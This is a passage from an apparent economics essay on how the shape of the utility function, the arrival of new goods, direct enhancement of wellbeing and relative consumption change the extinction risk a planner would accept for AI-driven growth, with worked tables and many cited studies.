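| Consumption after a successful gamble | γ = 2 throughout | γ = 2 up to 5 times, then 1 |
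|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 13% | 14% |
| 55 times | 14% | 18% |
| 1,000 times | 14% | 24% |
| 1 million times | 14% | 35% |
| Infinite | 14% | 100% |

For a 55-fold gain, switching to log utility at five times today's consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about four percentage points. To justify a 50 percent risk, consumption would have to rise almost a trillionfold. If the switch came at 1,000 times today's consumption, infinite consumption would still justify any risk short of certainty, but to justify a 50 percent risk, consumption would have to rise by a factor with more than 2,000 digits. So the shape of the utility function at very high consumption is decisive only in extreme scenarios.

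Jones's growth model is one of them. It assumes that 10 percent growth continues forever, so people reach 1,000 times today's consumption in 69 years. With the two-part function, the acceptable risk for that growth is 12 percent, compared with 4.9 percent when γ is 2 throughout. More than three-quarters of the extra benefit with AI comes after consumption has passed 1,000 times today's, where nobody has any evidence about γ.

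A bounded utility function can justify large extinction risks if its ceiling is high, although Growiec and Prettner write that only unbounded utility could overturn their finding that the planner should be very cautious about AI. For example, if γ is 1 up to 1,000 times today's consumption and 2 beyond that, utility can never exceed 13.9, but infinite consumption justifies a 57 percent risk of extinction.

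Suen (2009), in *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, gives a general test. Utility has a ceiling if γ approaches a limit above 1 as consumption grows, and has no ceiling if the limit is below 1. When the limit is exactly 1, utility may or may not have a ceiling, although Suen says it has none. At high consumption, a γ of 1 + 2/log c gives utility a ceiling, while a γ of 1 + 1/log c does not. At a million times today's consumption these two values are 1.14 and 1.07, so a planner could not realistically measure γ well enough to know which one applied.

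### The main alternatives

Economists use several other functions in which γ changes smoothly. The table leaves out the constants that set the scale of utility and the value of being alive.

| Function | Utility | γ at consumption c | Is there a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) | −e^(−ac) | a·c, rising without limit | Yes |
| Subsistence, or Stone–Geary | (c − s)^(1−θ)/(1−θ) | θ·c/(c − s), falling towards θ | Only if θ is above 1 |
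| Hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA) | (m + nc)^(1−1/n)/(n − 1) | c/(m + nc), approaching 1/n | Only if n is below 1 |
| Expo-power | −e^(−a·c^(1−r)) | r + a(1 − r)·c^(1−r), rising without limit | Yes, if a is positive and r is below 1 |
| Pareto | 1 − (s/(c + s))^k | (k + 1)·c/(c + s), rising towards k + 1 | Yes |

HARA is a family that includes all the others except expo-power, and CRRA is the case in which m is zero.

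The comparison assumes that γ is 1 today under every function and that life today scores 6. It uses a = 1 for CARA, s = 1/4 and θ = 3/4 for the subsistence form, a = 1 and r = 1/2 for expo-power, and s = k = 1 for Pareto utility. The last four columns show the acceptable extinction risk for different gains in consumption.

| Function | γ at 55 times today's consumption | 2 times | 10 times | 55 times | Infinite |
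|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 1 | 10% | 28% | 40% | 100% |
| CARA | 55 | 10% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Subsistence | 0.75 | 11% | 31% | 49% | 100% |
| Expo-power | 4.2 | 10% | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| Pareto | 2.0 | 10% | 21% | 24% | 25% |

The functions are almost indistinguishable for a doubling of consumption, but for a 55-fold gain the acceptable risk ranges from 14 to 49 percent. A reliable estimate of γ = 1 at today's incomes therefore wouldn't be enough to determine how much risk to take for very large gains.

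CARA is the least plausible of these. It implies that wealth doesn't affect how people feel about a gamble over a fixed number of dollars, so a billionaire would be as reluctant as a shop assistant to stake $10,000 on a coin toss. Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, notes that CARA is mathematically convenient but that economists widely regard its implications as very unrealistic.

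The subsistence form assumes that consumption adds to utility only above a minimum, s, which is $10,000 a year in the example. People close to the minimum are very averse to risk because a small loss takes away most of what they have above it. Someone consuming $12,000 has a γ of 4.5. As people grow richer, the minimum matters less and γ falls, so a planner who uses this form should accept more risk for large gains than today's γ suggests.

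In *Pareto utility* (2013), Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues listed four properties a utility function should have and proposed the Pareto form because it has all four. Under this form, richer people are less averse to gambling a given number of dollars but more averse to gambling a given share of their consumption. Ikefuji and colleagues recommend it for catastrophic risks because it gives a usable answer whatever the probabilities of different outcomes.

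John Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) shows that, under CRRA utility, a small change in the assumed probabilities can leave a gamble with no finite expected utility. At γ = 2, utility has an upper limit but no lower limit. If utility is 7 − 1/c, living on a thousandth of today's consumption has a utility of −993, far below the zero assigned to death. The planner would therefore prefer certain extinction to a gamble with a 1 percent chance of that poverty and a 99 percent chance of infinite wealth. This is a serious flaw if AI could leave people alive but destitute.

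Pareto utility has a floor, but that floor may be too high. In the example, a year with no consumption has a utility of 4, so no level of consumption makes life worse than death. But an extra dollar is worth only four times as much to someone who consumes nothing as to the average American, which is hard to believe.

### Whether γ rises or falls with wealth

Investment choices offer one test of whether γ changes with wealth. With CRRA utility, the fraction of their wealth that people put into risky assets doesn't depend on how wealthy they are. If γ rises with wealth, richer people should put in a smaller fraction. Comparisons of rich and poor households have had conflicting results, partly because researchers disagree about whether to count houses and future earnings as wealth.

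Following the same households as their wealth changes is more informative. The evidence Levy cites for a constant γ includes a study of American households by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel and one of Italian households by Pierre-André Chiappori and Monica Paiella. Both found that the fraction in risky assets changed little when wealth rose or fell. But Brunnermeier and Nagel also found that households were slow to adjust their investments, which would keep the fraction steady in the short run even if γ varied.

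The effect would also be small over the changes seen in these studies. If γ followed the Pareto example, a 20 percent rise in consumption would raise γ from 1 to 1.09, and someone with half their wealth in shares should cut that proportion to about 46 percent. Ordinary movements in share prices can easily hide such a change.

A γ measured from wealth can also differ from the γ for consumption used in models of AI growth. If one percent more wealth raises someone's consumption by only half a percent, a γ of 2 for consumption will look like a γ of 1 for wealth. If people spend a smaller share of their wealth as they get richer, the γ measured from wealth can appear constant or falling even though the γ for consumption rises with consumption.

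In laboratory experiments, γ tends to rise with the stakes. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that participants became more cautious when real prizes grew from a few dollars to several hundred. The expo-power function they fitted to these choices implies a γ of about 0.9 at winnings of $100. Applied to annual consumption of $40,000, it would imply a γ of about 49, so it can't describe the value of consumption.

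Levy instead asks which values of γ lead to absurd choices. For the lower limit, he imagines a gamble that gives a person a 1 percent chance of ending up with all the world's wealth, about $1,000 trillion, and otherwise leaves them with $1. Someone with a γ below 0.75 would prefer this to $10 million for certain. At γ = 0.5, they would even turn down nearly $100 billion. For the upper limit, he imagines a choice between $1 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 1 cent and a larger sum. Anyone with a γ above 1.15 would refuse the gamble even if the larger sum were all the world's wealth. Levy concludes that γ must lie between 0.75 and 1.15.

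His upper limit rules out γ = 2 only if γ stays at 2 all the way down to a penny. If γ is 0.5 below $1,000 and 2 above it, a person will take the gamble for any prize over about $3.60, which is sensible, and their utility still has a ceiling. The example is therefore as much an argument against a constant γ as for log utility, and it doesn't show what γ is at high consumption.

### The theoretical case for a ceiling

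The principles of rational choice may settle the shape of the tail if observation can't. The argument starts from Bernoulli and Cramer's St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each tails. If the first prize is 1 ducat, someone with log utility who owned nothing else would value the ticket at 2 ducats, even though the expected prize is infinite. *Catastrophical Risk* (2002) points out that a ceiling on utility is enough to solve the puzzle but isn't necessary.

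In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger observed that this solution fails if the prizes grow faster. Suppose a person has log utility, and the first heads multiplies their consumption by 7 if it comes on the first toss, by 55 on the second, by about 3,000 on the third, by 9 million on the fourth, by 79 trillion on the fifth, and so on. Each prize adds twice as much utility as the one before and is half as likely, so each adds the same amount to expected utility. The list never ends, so the total is infinite. A game like this exists for any utility function without a ceiling.

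Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, explain why infinite expected utility contradicts the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose a person prefers a holiday to a day at work, and a ticket for Menger's game has infinite expected utility. Then a day at work with any chance of winning the ticket, even one in a trillion, is better than the holiday. This violates the axioms, which require that a small enough chance of something good not reverse an existing preference.

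Economists can avoid this problem by excluding gambles with infinite expected utility or by using only utility functions with a ceiling and a floor. Kenneth Arrow took the second approach in the 1960s. A ceiling generally requires γ to exceed 1 at high consumption, while a floor requires it to be below 1 near zero consumption. On this view, γ should rise through 1 as consumption grows, as it does in the Pareto form.

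Menger considered a ceiling on utility but didn't think it solved the puzzle. He suggested instead that people underestimate small probabilities. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is a foundation of modern decision theory, called bounded utility reasonable but mathematically awkward. He acknowledged only in the second edition that his own axioms required it.

For AI, the axioms rule out combining unbounded utility with a possible singularity, but they don't determine which assumption to give up. Nobody could pay the prizes in Menger's game, and a planner who believes physical resources limit consumption can keep log utility without contradiction. The axioms also don't determine how high a ceiling on utility should be. They allow both the function with γ = 1 up to 1,000 times today's consumption, under which a singularity justifies a 57 percent risk, and one under which it justifies only 14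 percent.

### The costs of having a ceiling or not

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that a ceiling also leads to strange choices. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for 100 years at 0.999 times that probability, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

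Beckstead and Thomas call someone "timid" if they refuse all further exchanges at some point, because no increase in the prize can then make up for a slight fall in its probability. They call someone "reckless" if they would give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Anyone who is neither must deny that if A is better than B, and B than C, then A is better than C. Under expected utility theory, a person is timid if their utility has a ceiling and reckless if it doesn't.

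Once everyone consumes 550 times today's average, a planner with γ = 2 would refuse even infinite wealth if it carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction. A planner with log utility would accept almost 1,000 successive tenfold increases in consumption, each carrying the same risk, by which point the chance of survival would be about 37 percent. After that, this planner would also refuse unless offered much larger multiples, like the prizes in Menger's game.

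Timid people can also be extremely averse to risk when the odds are ordinary. Suppose people will consume 1,000 times today's average if a coin lands heads, and today's average if it lands tails. With γ = 2, the planner would give up at most about $40 a year per person on tails to make consumption infinite on heads.

Even with a ceiling on utility, people may still bet on remote possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the world's value is already near its ceiling, it may be better to help a few people in the unlikely case that the historians are wrong than to help everyone alive in the likely case that they are right. The same can happen with consumption. Suppose a planner with γ = 2 is 99.8 percent sure that everyone consumes 550 times today's average, but thinks there is a 0.2 percent chance that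 everyone still consumes today's average. The planner would rather double consumption in the unlikely case than in the likely one.

Recklessness is at least as serious a problem. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under a few weak assumptions, any reckless person, including the planner with log utility, must prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. So if a singularity is possible, the planner would choose whichever policy makes one most likely. For example, the planner would prefer a two-in-a-million chance of infinite consumption, with extinction otherwise, to a one-in-a-million chance with a safe, prosperous future otherwise.

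One could ignore probabilities below some threshold, as Nicolas Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But the answer can then depend on how finely one divides the outcomes, since ten happy years could unfold in countless ways, each very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas construct a version that avoids this problem but still permits bets just above the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a planner with log utility would accept a 99.99 percent risk of extinction for infinite consumption.

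The objections to timidity are stronger for lives than for consumption. Saving ten times as many lives seems about ten times as good, whether the number rises from 10 to 100 or from a million to 10 million. But someone who already has everything they want may gain little from a tenfold increase in consumption, so it is reasonable for them to refuse a 0.1 percent risk of death to get it. That judgement could change if AI created goods unlike anything people can buy today.

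A limit on how much consumption can add to a year of life doesn't limit the value of adding more lives, because Jones's planner adds up everyone's wellbeing. At γ = 2, the planner would refuse a 15 percent risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, but would accept a 99 percent risk if success made the population more than 100 times larger.

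## New goods, better goods and direct improvement of wellbeing

The value of a tenfold rise in consumption to someone who already has everything money can buy depends on whether new goods become available. Past growth has brought new goods, such as telephones and recorded music, as well as more bread and cloth. Estimates of γ from choices made at one time reflect how quickly marginal utility falls for the goods then on sale, so they may understate the value of growth if it brings goods that don't yet exist.

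### A ceiling for each good

In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, economist Philip Trammell imagines a society called the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is the horse. Its economists would probably find that utility approaches a ceiling as people get more horses. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than a member of the Horde could be with any number of horses. If utility depended only on a single quantity, consumption, the American would have to consume more than an infinite amount.

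Trammell's solution is to give each kind of good its own ceiling. If there are n kinds, all equally expensive, a person with consumption c will spend c/n on each, and total utility is n·f(c/n), where f is the utility from one kind. He uses a CRRA function with γ above 1 for f, and doesn't let it fall below zero, so a new good cannot hurt people who don't buy it. With n and c both set to 1 today, γ = 2 and life today scoring 6, total utility is

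7n − n²/c

If n never changes, utility is the earlier function 7 − 1/c, which has a ceiling of 7. If n grows in proportion to c, utility is 6c, which has no ceiling. The table shows the acceptable extinction risk in the one-off gamble.

| Kinds of good after a successful gamble | Consumption 10 times today's | 55 times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Twice as many | 56% | 57% | 57% |
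| Growing with the square root of consumption | 72% | 88% | 100% |
| Growing in step with consumption | 90% | 98% | 100% |

Doubling the range of goods, n, raises utility far more than raising consumption from 10 times today's level to infinity. If consumption rises 55-fold, n has to grow by only 43 percent to justify the same 40 percent extinction risk that log utility would justify.

These results require new goods to be different enough that old ones can't replace them. Growth models since Paul Romer's 1990 paper usually treat varieties as substitutes, so a person with enough of the old goods can reach any level of utility. In Trammell's model, no amount of some goods makes up for the lack of others. He accepts that many real products are substitutes. For example, a loaf of bread twice the usual size adds nothing to n, because anyone could have bought two ordinary loaves.

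New goods may also resemble each other more as their number grows. David Hummels and Volodymyr Lugovskyy model this crowding in *Trade in Ideal Varieties*, where each new variety adds less as the market gets larger. If the first batch of new goods added half as much to n as all of today's goods, the next a quarter, and so on, n would never exceed 2. Utility would again have a ceiling, and the acceptable risk could not exceed 57 percent.

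The formula also attributes the whole value of being alive to goods, so doubling the range of goods doubles that value. If half of today's utility came from things nobody buys, such as friendship and sunlight, twice as many kinds of goods and infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of 45 percent instead of 57 percent.

The model has the advantage that it no longer rates poor people as better off dead. Below about $11,400 a year, a person does better to buy fewer kinds of goods, and utility stays positive down to zero consumption. But in that range utility rises in a straight line with consumption, so very poor people would be willing to stake all they have on any fair bet, which is hard to believe.

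### What today's choices reveal about γ

People who save expect to spend the money on a wider range of goods, so they have more reason to save than the ordinary Ramsey rule allows for. Trammell's version of the rule is

interest rate = impatience + γ × (growth of consumption − growth of n)

With an interest rate of 3 percent, impatience of 1 percent and consumption growth of 2 percent, the ordinary rule gives a γ of 1. If γ is really 2, the same figures imply that n grows by 1 percent a year, in proportion to the square root of consumption. An economist who inferred γ from interest rates would get 1 and accept a 40 percent risk of extinction for a 55-fold gain. One who inferred it from gambles at a single date would get 2 and accept a 14 percent risk for the same gain. The correct figure in this model is 88 percent.

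Trammell points out that investors seem more averse to risk than to uneven consumption over time, as his model predicts. He doesn't claim that new goods are the main reason, since habits or comparisons with other people could have the same effect. The corrected estimates above show the opposite pattern, with a γ of about 1 for risk and 3 for saving. New goods don't explain that gap, because in Trammell's rule consumption growth still responds to interest rates by a factor of 1/γ if n grows steadily.

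Estimates of γ already include some of the benefit of variety, because someone who gets a pay rise can try products that are new to them. Michelacci, Paciello and Pozzi, in *The Extensive Margin of Aggregate Consumption Demand*, found that about half of the change in American spending on non-durable goods comes from changes in which products households buy. The estimates don't include the benefit of products that nobody can buy yet.

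New goods also change the result of Jones's year-by-year model. His planner refused an AI with 10 percent growth and a 2 percent annual risk of extinction at every value of γ. But if n grows with the square root of consumption, the first year of AI raises utility by almost 6 percent, and each later year raises it by at least 5 percent. The planner would then start using the AI and never stop, even though extinction would eventually be almost certain.

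Models in which people become more cautious as they get richer depend on people running out of things they would rather buy than safety. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that growth models overstate how far people will turn from consumption to other goods. He suggests that people worried about humanity's long-term survival might want to slow the introduction of new products for a time.

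AI could bring large quantities of familiar goods, many new ones, or both, and we may not be able to tell which from economic growth figures. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy where food production grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, whose output grows by only 1 percent a year. People spend a growing share of their income on quartets, so measured growth falls towards 1 percent, even though utility is higher than it would have been without them.

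In another of his examples, each good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as old books online nearly are, and people shift their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Measured output grows about 55-fold in each period, while utility rises by a fixed amount. Utility is therefore logarithmic in measured output, even though each good can provide only limited utility. But at any one date, utility from scarce goods rises with the square root of a person's budget, so people's choices would imply a γ of 0.5. In this example, an estimate from today's choices would overstate the value of future growth.

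### Historical evidence on new and better goods

Official statistics miss much of the benefit of new products. According to Postrel, in *How well can economists measure variety*, American price collectors return each month to look for the same items, such as a box of Tide of a certain weight. The best-known evidence of what this approach can miss comes from lighting. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the light output of lamps since Babylonian times and what that light cost. Traditional price indices track what people pay for lamps and fuel but largely miss improvements in how much light they get, so they have overstated the rise in the price of light since the beginning of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

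In a 1996 study, Jerry Hausman estimated the value of a new breakfast cereal, Apple Cinnamon Cheerios. He used supermarket data to work out how sales varied with price, then extended the demand curve to the price at which nobody would buy the cereal, which was about twice the actual price. The area between the curve and the actual price is the benefit to buyers. From this he calculated that the consumer price index for cereal might be about 25 percent too high because it ignored new brands, or 20 percent after allowing for their effect on the prices of other cereals.

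Christian Broda and David Weinstein applied similar reasoning to whole economies. In 2006 they estimated that the number of product varieties imported by the United States had tripled between 1972 and 2001, and that Americans would give up 2.6 percent of national income to keep the wider choice. In 2010, using barcode data on household purchases, they found that allowing for new and discontinued products lowered measured inflation by 0.8 percentage points a year.

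These estimates depend on how much the most eager buyers would pay, which researchers rarely observe. Broda and Weinstein assume that some demand remains however high the price rises. Diewert and Feenstra (2019), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, compared this with the assumption that demand falls to zero at some finite price. Broda and Weinstein's assumption made the estimated benefit of new frozen juice products about five times as large.

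A recent study by Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink extends the evidence to most of the twentieth century. They used language models to extract product details from 5.1 million listings in Sears catalogues, then estimated how much of each price reflected quality. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026), American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold on standard measures. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) gives the example of a $5.98 dress, which was plaid gingham in 1922 but ornate and made entirely of silk in 1928.

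Robert Gordon had reached a different conclusion about clothing from the same catalogues. In *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*, he found that comparing only identical dresses from one catalogue to the next misses price increases that come with new styles, so correcting for this raises measured inflation. The paradox in his title arises if economists assume that price indices have always overstated inflation. If the error had always been about 1.5 percentage points a year, as the Sears result implies, people four centuries ago would have been about 400 times poorer than the uncorrected figures suggest, too poor to survive, let alone enjoy the feasts that Bruegel painted.

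### Unbounded utility or mismeasured consumption

Most of this evidence shows that consumption has grown faster than the statistics suggest, not that utility has no ceiling. Suppose a recorded tenfold rise in consumption is really a 38-fold rise, the same proportional error as in the Sears study. Correcting the error raises the acceptable extinction risk only from 13 to 14 percent at γ = 2, but from 28 to 38 percent under log utility.

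Mismeasured prices can also distort estimates of γ from long-run trends. Suppose recorded consumption grew by 2 percent a year and the VSL by 3.2 percent, which gives an income elasticity of 1.6, within the range that Costa and Kahn found. If true inflation was 1.5 points lower than recorded, consumption actually grew by 3.5 percent and the VSL by 4.7 percent. The elasticity then falls to about 1.3, which lowers the implied γ from about 1.4 to 1.2.

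A new good raises the ceiling only if no quantity of older goods could replace it. A hundred or so candles give as much light as a bright bulb, so most of the gain in lighting is cheaper light. A telephone call to another continent is harder to replace with any amount of what people could buy in 1800. Nordhaus proposed valuing such goods by finding the income that would make someone just as happy without them. Trammell replies that in some cases no income would be high enough, so a better price index can't solve the problem.

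The personal computer shows how much one important invention might raise the ceiling. *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers* (Greenwood and Kopecky, 2007) estimates a gain worth 2 to 3 percent of consumption, using a utility function that stays finite when people have no computers. In the formula 7n − n²/c, a 1 percent increase in n is worth about 5 percent of consumption today. So even if the whole gain came from a wider range of goods, computers raised n by at most about 0.6 percent. Doubling n would take more than a hundred inventions that each raised it by that percentage. AI might produce them quickly, but a 55-fold rise in consumption doesn't guarantee that they will appear.

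### Lifetime utility since 1940

Another approach tries to measure growth in utility without measuring consumption at all. The VSL equals the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of one more dollar. Interest rates reveal how quickly people expect the value of that dollar to fall. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, combine the two:

growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + impatience − interest rate

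For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones use growth in the value of a statistical life (VSL) of 6.0 percent a year, impatience of 1 percent and an interest rate of 4.7 percent, without adjusting for inflation. These figures imply that lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold in total. If they instead assume the VSL rose in proportion to income, the increase is about fivefold. Conventional calculations give roughly a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised the upper limit on utility, whereas Jones's 2023 models kept that limit fixed.

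The period since 1980 is hard to reconcile with Trammell and Jones's interpretation. In their main calculation, lifetime utility falls by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024, or about a fifth in total, even though those years brought the internet and the smartphone. The decline may come partly from joining Costa and Kahn's estimates of the value of a statistical life, which end in 1980, to a government figure for 2024. The result is also very sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones report that if the correct rate is 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

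Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* lists other possible explanations for the large increase. The VSL may have risen more slowly than Costa and Kahn thought, or people may have come to fear death more for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven. Their beliefs about how dangerous jobs are may have changed, or the value of a dollar may have fallen faster than savers expected. Trammell considers the result modest evidence for all of these, as well as for faster growth in utility.

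Even if a year of life had become five times as good since 1940, that wouldn't prove that the ceiling on utility had risen. If consumption per person grew by 2 percent a year, the ordinary function 7 − 1/c makes a year of life today about 3.5 times as good as in 1940. A bounded function can produce a large past increase because life at low incomes comes out as barely worth living. The size of that increase is little guide to how much better life could become.

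### A day still has 24 hours

Consumption takes time as well as money. In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), the economist Gary Becker described households as combining purchases with their own time to produce what they value. Going to a concert, for example, requires both a ticket and an evening. Staffan Linder, a Swedish economist, argued in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970) that as people grow richer, time becomes scarce relative to goods, so they use more goods per hour and neglect pleasures that can't be hurried.

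Trammell's formula adds up the utility from every kind of good, as though enjoying a new one never took time from the others. Anyone can now open *The Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, but reading it still takes many hours. If the enjoyment of each good is proportional to the time spent on it, doubling the number of goods halves the time for each and adds no enjoyment by itself. A new good then helps only if an hour spent on it is better than an hour spent on what it replaces, or if it relieves boredom.

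Suppose a person has 16 waking hours a day, all equally good, and AI provides a new entertainment that makes one of them twice as good. Utility rises by a sixteenth, which would justify an extinction risk of about 6 percent. Making all 16 hours twice as good would justify a risk of 50 percent. However many goods there are, the day's total utility can't exceed 16 times the value of the best possible hour.

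Some goods don't compete for people's time. A warm house improves every hour spent in it, and a washing machine frees hours for other things. If a third of waking time goes to chores and work that are valuable only for what they produce, and AI turned those hours into ordinary leisure without reducing what is produced, utility would rise by half. That would justify an extinction risk of 33 percent, but the gain can happen only once.

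### Raising wellbeing directly

Having a limited number of hours doesn't limit how good each hour can feel. Drugs, brain implants, gene editing or artificial minds might improve experience without any change in consumption. We can't infer from estimates of γ how large that improvement could be, because the estimates come from people with roughly today's range of feelings.

The philosopher David Pearce argued in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that biotechnology could abolish suffering and replace it with "gradients" of wellbeing. People would still feel better or worse as their circumstances changed, which would let them learn and avoid danger, but their worst moments would be better than today's best. A 2019 medical report described a Scottish woman with unusual genes who felt almost no pain and very little anxiety. Her case suggests that biology can keep people's ordinary mood unusually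 high, though it doesn't show that wellbeing far above today's peaks is possible.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Nick Bostrom argues that human thoughts and feelings are probably a tiny part of what is possible, and that we may be unable to imagine the rest, just as chimpanzees can't imagine what it is like to be human. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while one meal or mating usually adds only a little to them. Designers of a digital mind wouldn't have to keep that imbalance. They could also run the mind faster, which would fit more experience into each hour and make limited time less of a constraint.

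The case for a much higher ceiling is strongest if wellbeing consists of pleasant experience that can vary greatly in intensity. A rough test is to ask how many ordinary days someone would give up for one extraordinary day. If missing a day counts as zero, a person who would give up ten days values the extraordinary day ten times as much as an ordinary one. But nobody can reliably make that comparison for experiences no one has had.

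If wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, the gain may be much smaller. In a 1974 thought experiment, Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that provides any experiences a person chooses. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, because they also want real achievements and relationships. Brain stimulation can also make a person or animal seek more of it without clearly producing pleasure. If the change to a person is great enough, the being who enjoys the result may no longer be the person who took the risk. Jones's planner would count that being's wellbeing anyway, but someone deciding for themselves might not.

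The extinction risk worth accepting for AI growth depends more on the maximum utility people can reach than on how quickly the marginal utility of consumption falls. At γ = 2, the maximum is 7, which limits the acceptable risk to 14 percent, but a maximum ten times today's utility would raise that limit to 90 percent. Direct improvement of wellbeing raises the maximum utility of each year of life, whereas longer life adds years.

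The acceptable extinction risk is lower if the improvement in quality of life comes later. In Jones's growth model with γ = 2, the acceptable risk is 75 percent if AI immediately raises growth to 10 percent and makes life ten times as good as today's after 50 years. It falls to 48 percent if people who declined the AI would reach the same quality of life after 100 years, because taking the risk would then bring the improvement only 50 years sooner.

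Even a small chance of a much better life can greatly raise the acceptable risk of extinction. In the one-off gamble with infinite consumption and γ = 2, suppose success has a 10 percent chance of making life ten times as good as it is now, and otherwise utility only reaches its ceiling of 7. Expected utility after success is then 12.3, which justifies a 51 percent risk of extinction. If the chance is 1 percent, the acceptable risk is 20 percent, compared with 14 percent for consumption alone.

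Technology that could produce extreme happiness might also produce extreme suffering. If there were a 10 percent chance of life ten times as good as today's and a 5 percent chance of life equally far below zero, the acceptable extinction risk would be 33 percent. If both chances were 10 percent, expected utility after success would be 5.6, less than today's 6. The planner should then refuse the gamble even with no risk of extinction.

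## Relative consumption and positional goods

The calculations so far assume that a tenfold rise in consumption benefits a person as much when everyone gets it as when only they do. But people also judge their lives by comparison with others. If this effect is strong, growth that everyone shares adds much less to each person's wellbeing than the same rise would if they alone received it, so it justifies a smaller risk of extinction.

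Thorstein Veblen described "conspicuous consumption", or spending meant to display wealth, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). In 1949 the economist James Duesenberry sought to explain why rich households save a larger share of their income than poor ones, although countries had not saved a larger share as they grew richer. He argued that families spend to keep up with others, so their saving depends on their income rank, and growth can't raise everyone's rank. Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), introduced the term "positional good" for something whose value to its owner depends on how much others have, such as a degree that helps someone get a job only while few applicants hold one. The economist Robert Frank compares competition for such goods to an arms race, because each family buys a bigger house to keep up with the others and none gets ahead.

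### Adding comparison to log utility

A simple way to include comparison is

u = ū + log c − s·log C

where c is a person's own consumption, C is average consumption, and s is the share of a private gain that disappears when everyone else gains too. Doubling one person's consumption adds 0.69 units of utility. Doubling everyone's adds only 0.35 units if s is a half.

In Jones's first model, with log utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the planner stops using AI when utility reaches 10. If people compare their consumption with others', the benefit of growth shrinks by the fraction s but the loss from extinction doesn't change, so the planner stops at 10(1 − s). Utility today is still 6, because it is inferred from the choices of workers who accept danger for a raise that their neighbours don't get.

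Jones's paper doesn't consider comparison, and the figures below are plain arithmetic. The last column gives the risk cutoff for a one-off gamble.

| s | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction | Cutoff for an immediate 55-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 28 times | 33 | 28% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 12 times | 25 | 22% | 35% |
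| 1/3 | 2.7 times | 10 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.5 | Today's | 0 | 0 | 25% |

When s is 0.4 or higher, the planner never starts using AI. At s = 0.5, the first year of AI would add 0.05 units of utility through growth and subtract 0.06 through the risk of extinction. Log utility with comparison can therefore lead to a more cautious choice than γ = 2 without comparison, where the planner uses AI for four and a half years.

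The one-off gamble is less sensitive. For infinite consumption, the cutoff is still 100 percent at any s below 1, because a logarithm multiplied by a half or a tenth is still unbounded. Concern for relative consumption can justify caution about large finite gains, but it doesn't lower the cutoff for a singularity that makes consumption infinite.

For the planner, comparison has the same effect as raising v from 6 to 6/(1 − s). Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued similarly about safety rules in 2001. Someone who buys extra safety alone can afford less of other things than their peers, but if a rule makes everybody buy it, nobody falls behind. They proposed raising the VSL that American agencies used from about $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million. The same proportional increase would raise v to between 7 and 10.5, which would cut AI use by Jones's planner from nearly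 30 years to none. Thomas Kniesner and W. Kip Viscusi rejected the adjustment in a reply.

Comparison matters more when gains are unequal. At s = 0.2, someone who compares themselves with the average would end up slightly worse off than today if their own consumption doubled while the average rose 55-fold.

A planner might also refuse to count envy, as John Harsanyi thought utilitarians should. Whether this changes the answer depends on what people get from consumption. If part of the pleasure of a raise comes from outranking others, that part cancels out when everyone gets the raise, so ignoring it doesn't make general growth more valuable. But if people get the full benefit of their own consumption and also resent what others have, ignoring the resentment restores ordinary log utility and the one-in-three risk. The two accounts predict the same choices, so we can't tell from behaviour which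 is right.

### Survey choices, neighbours and lotteries

In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked students and staff at Harvard's public health school to choose between two societies with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the first, giving up half their real income to earn more than others.

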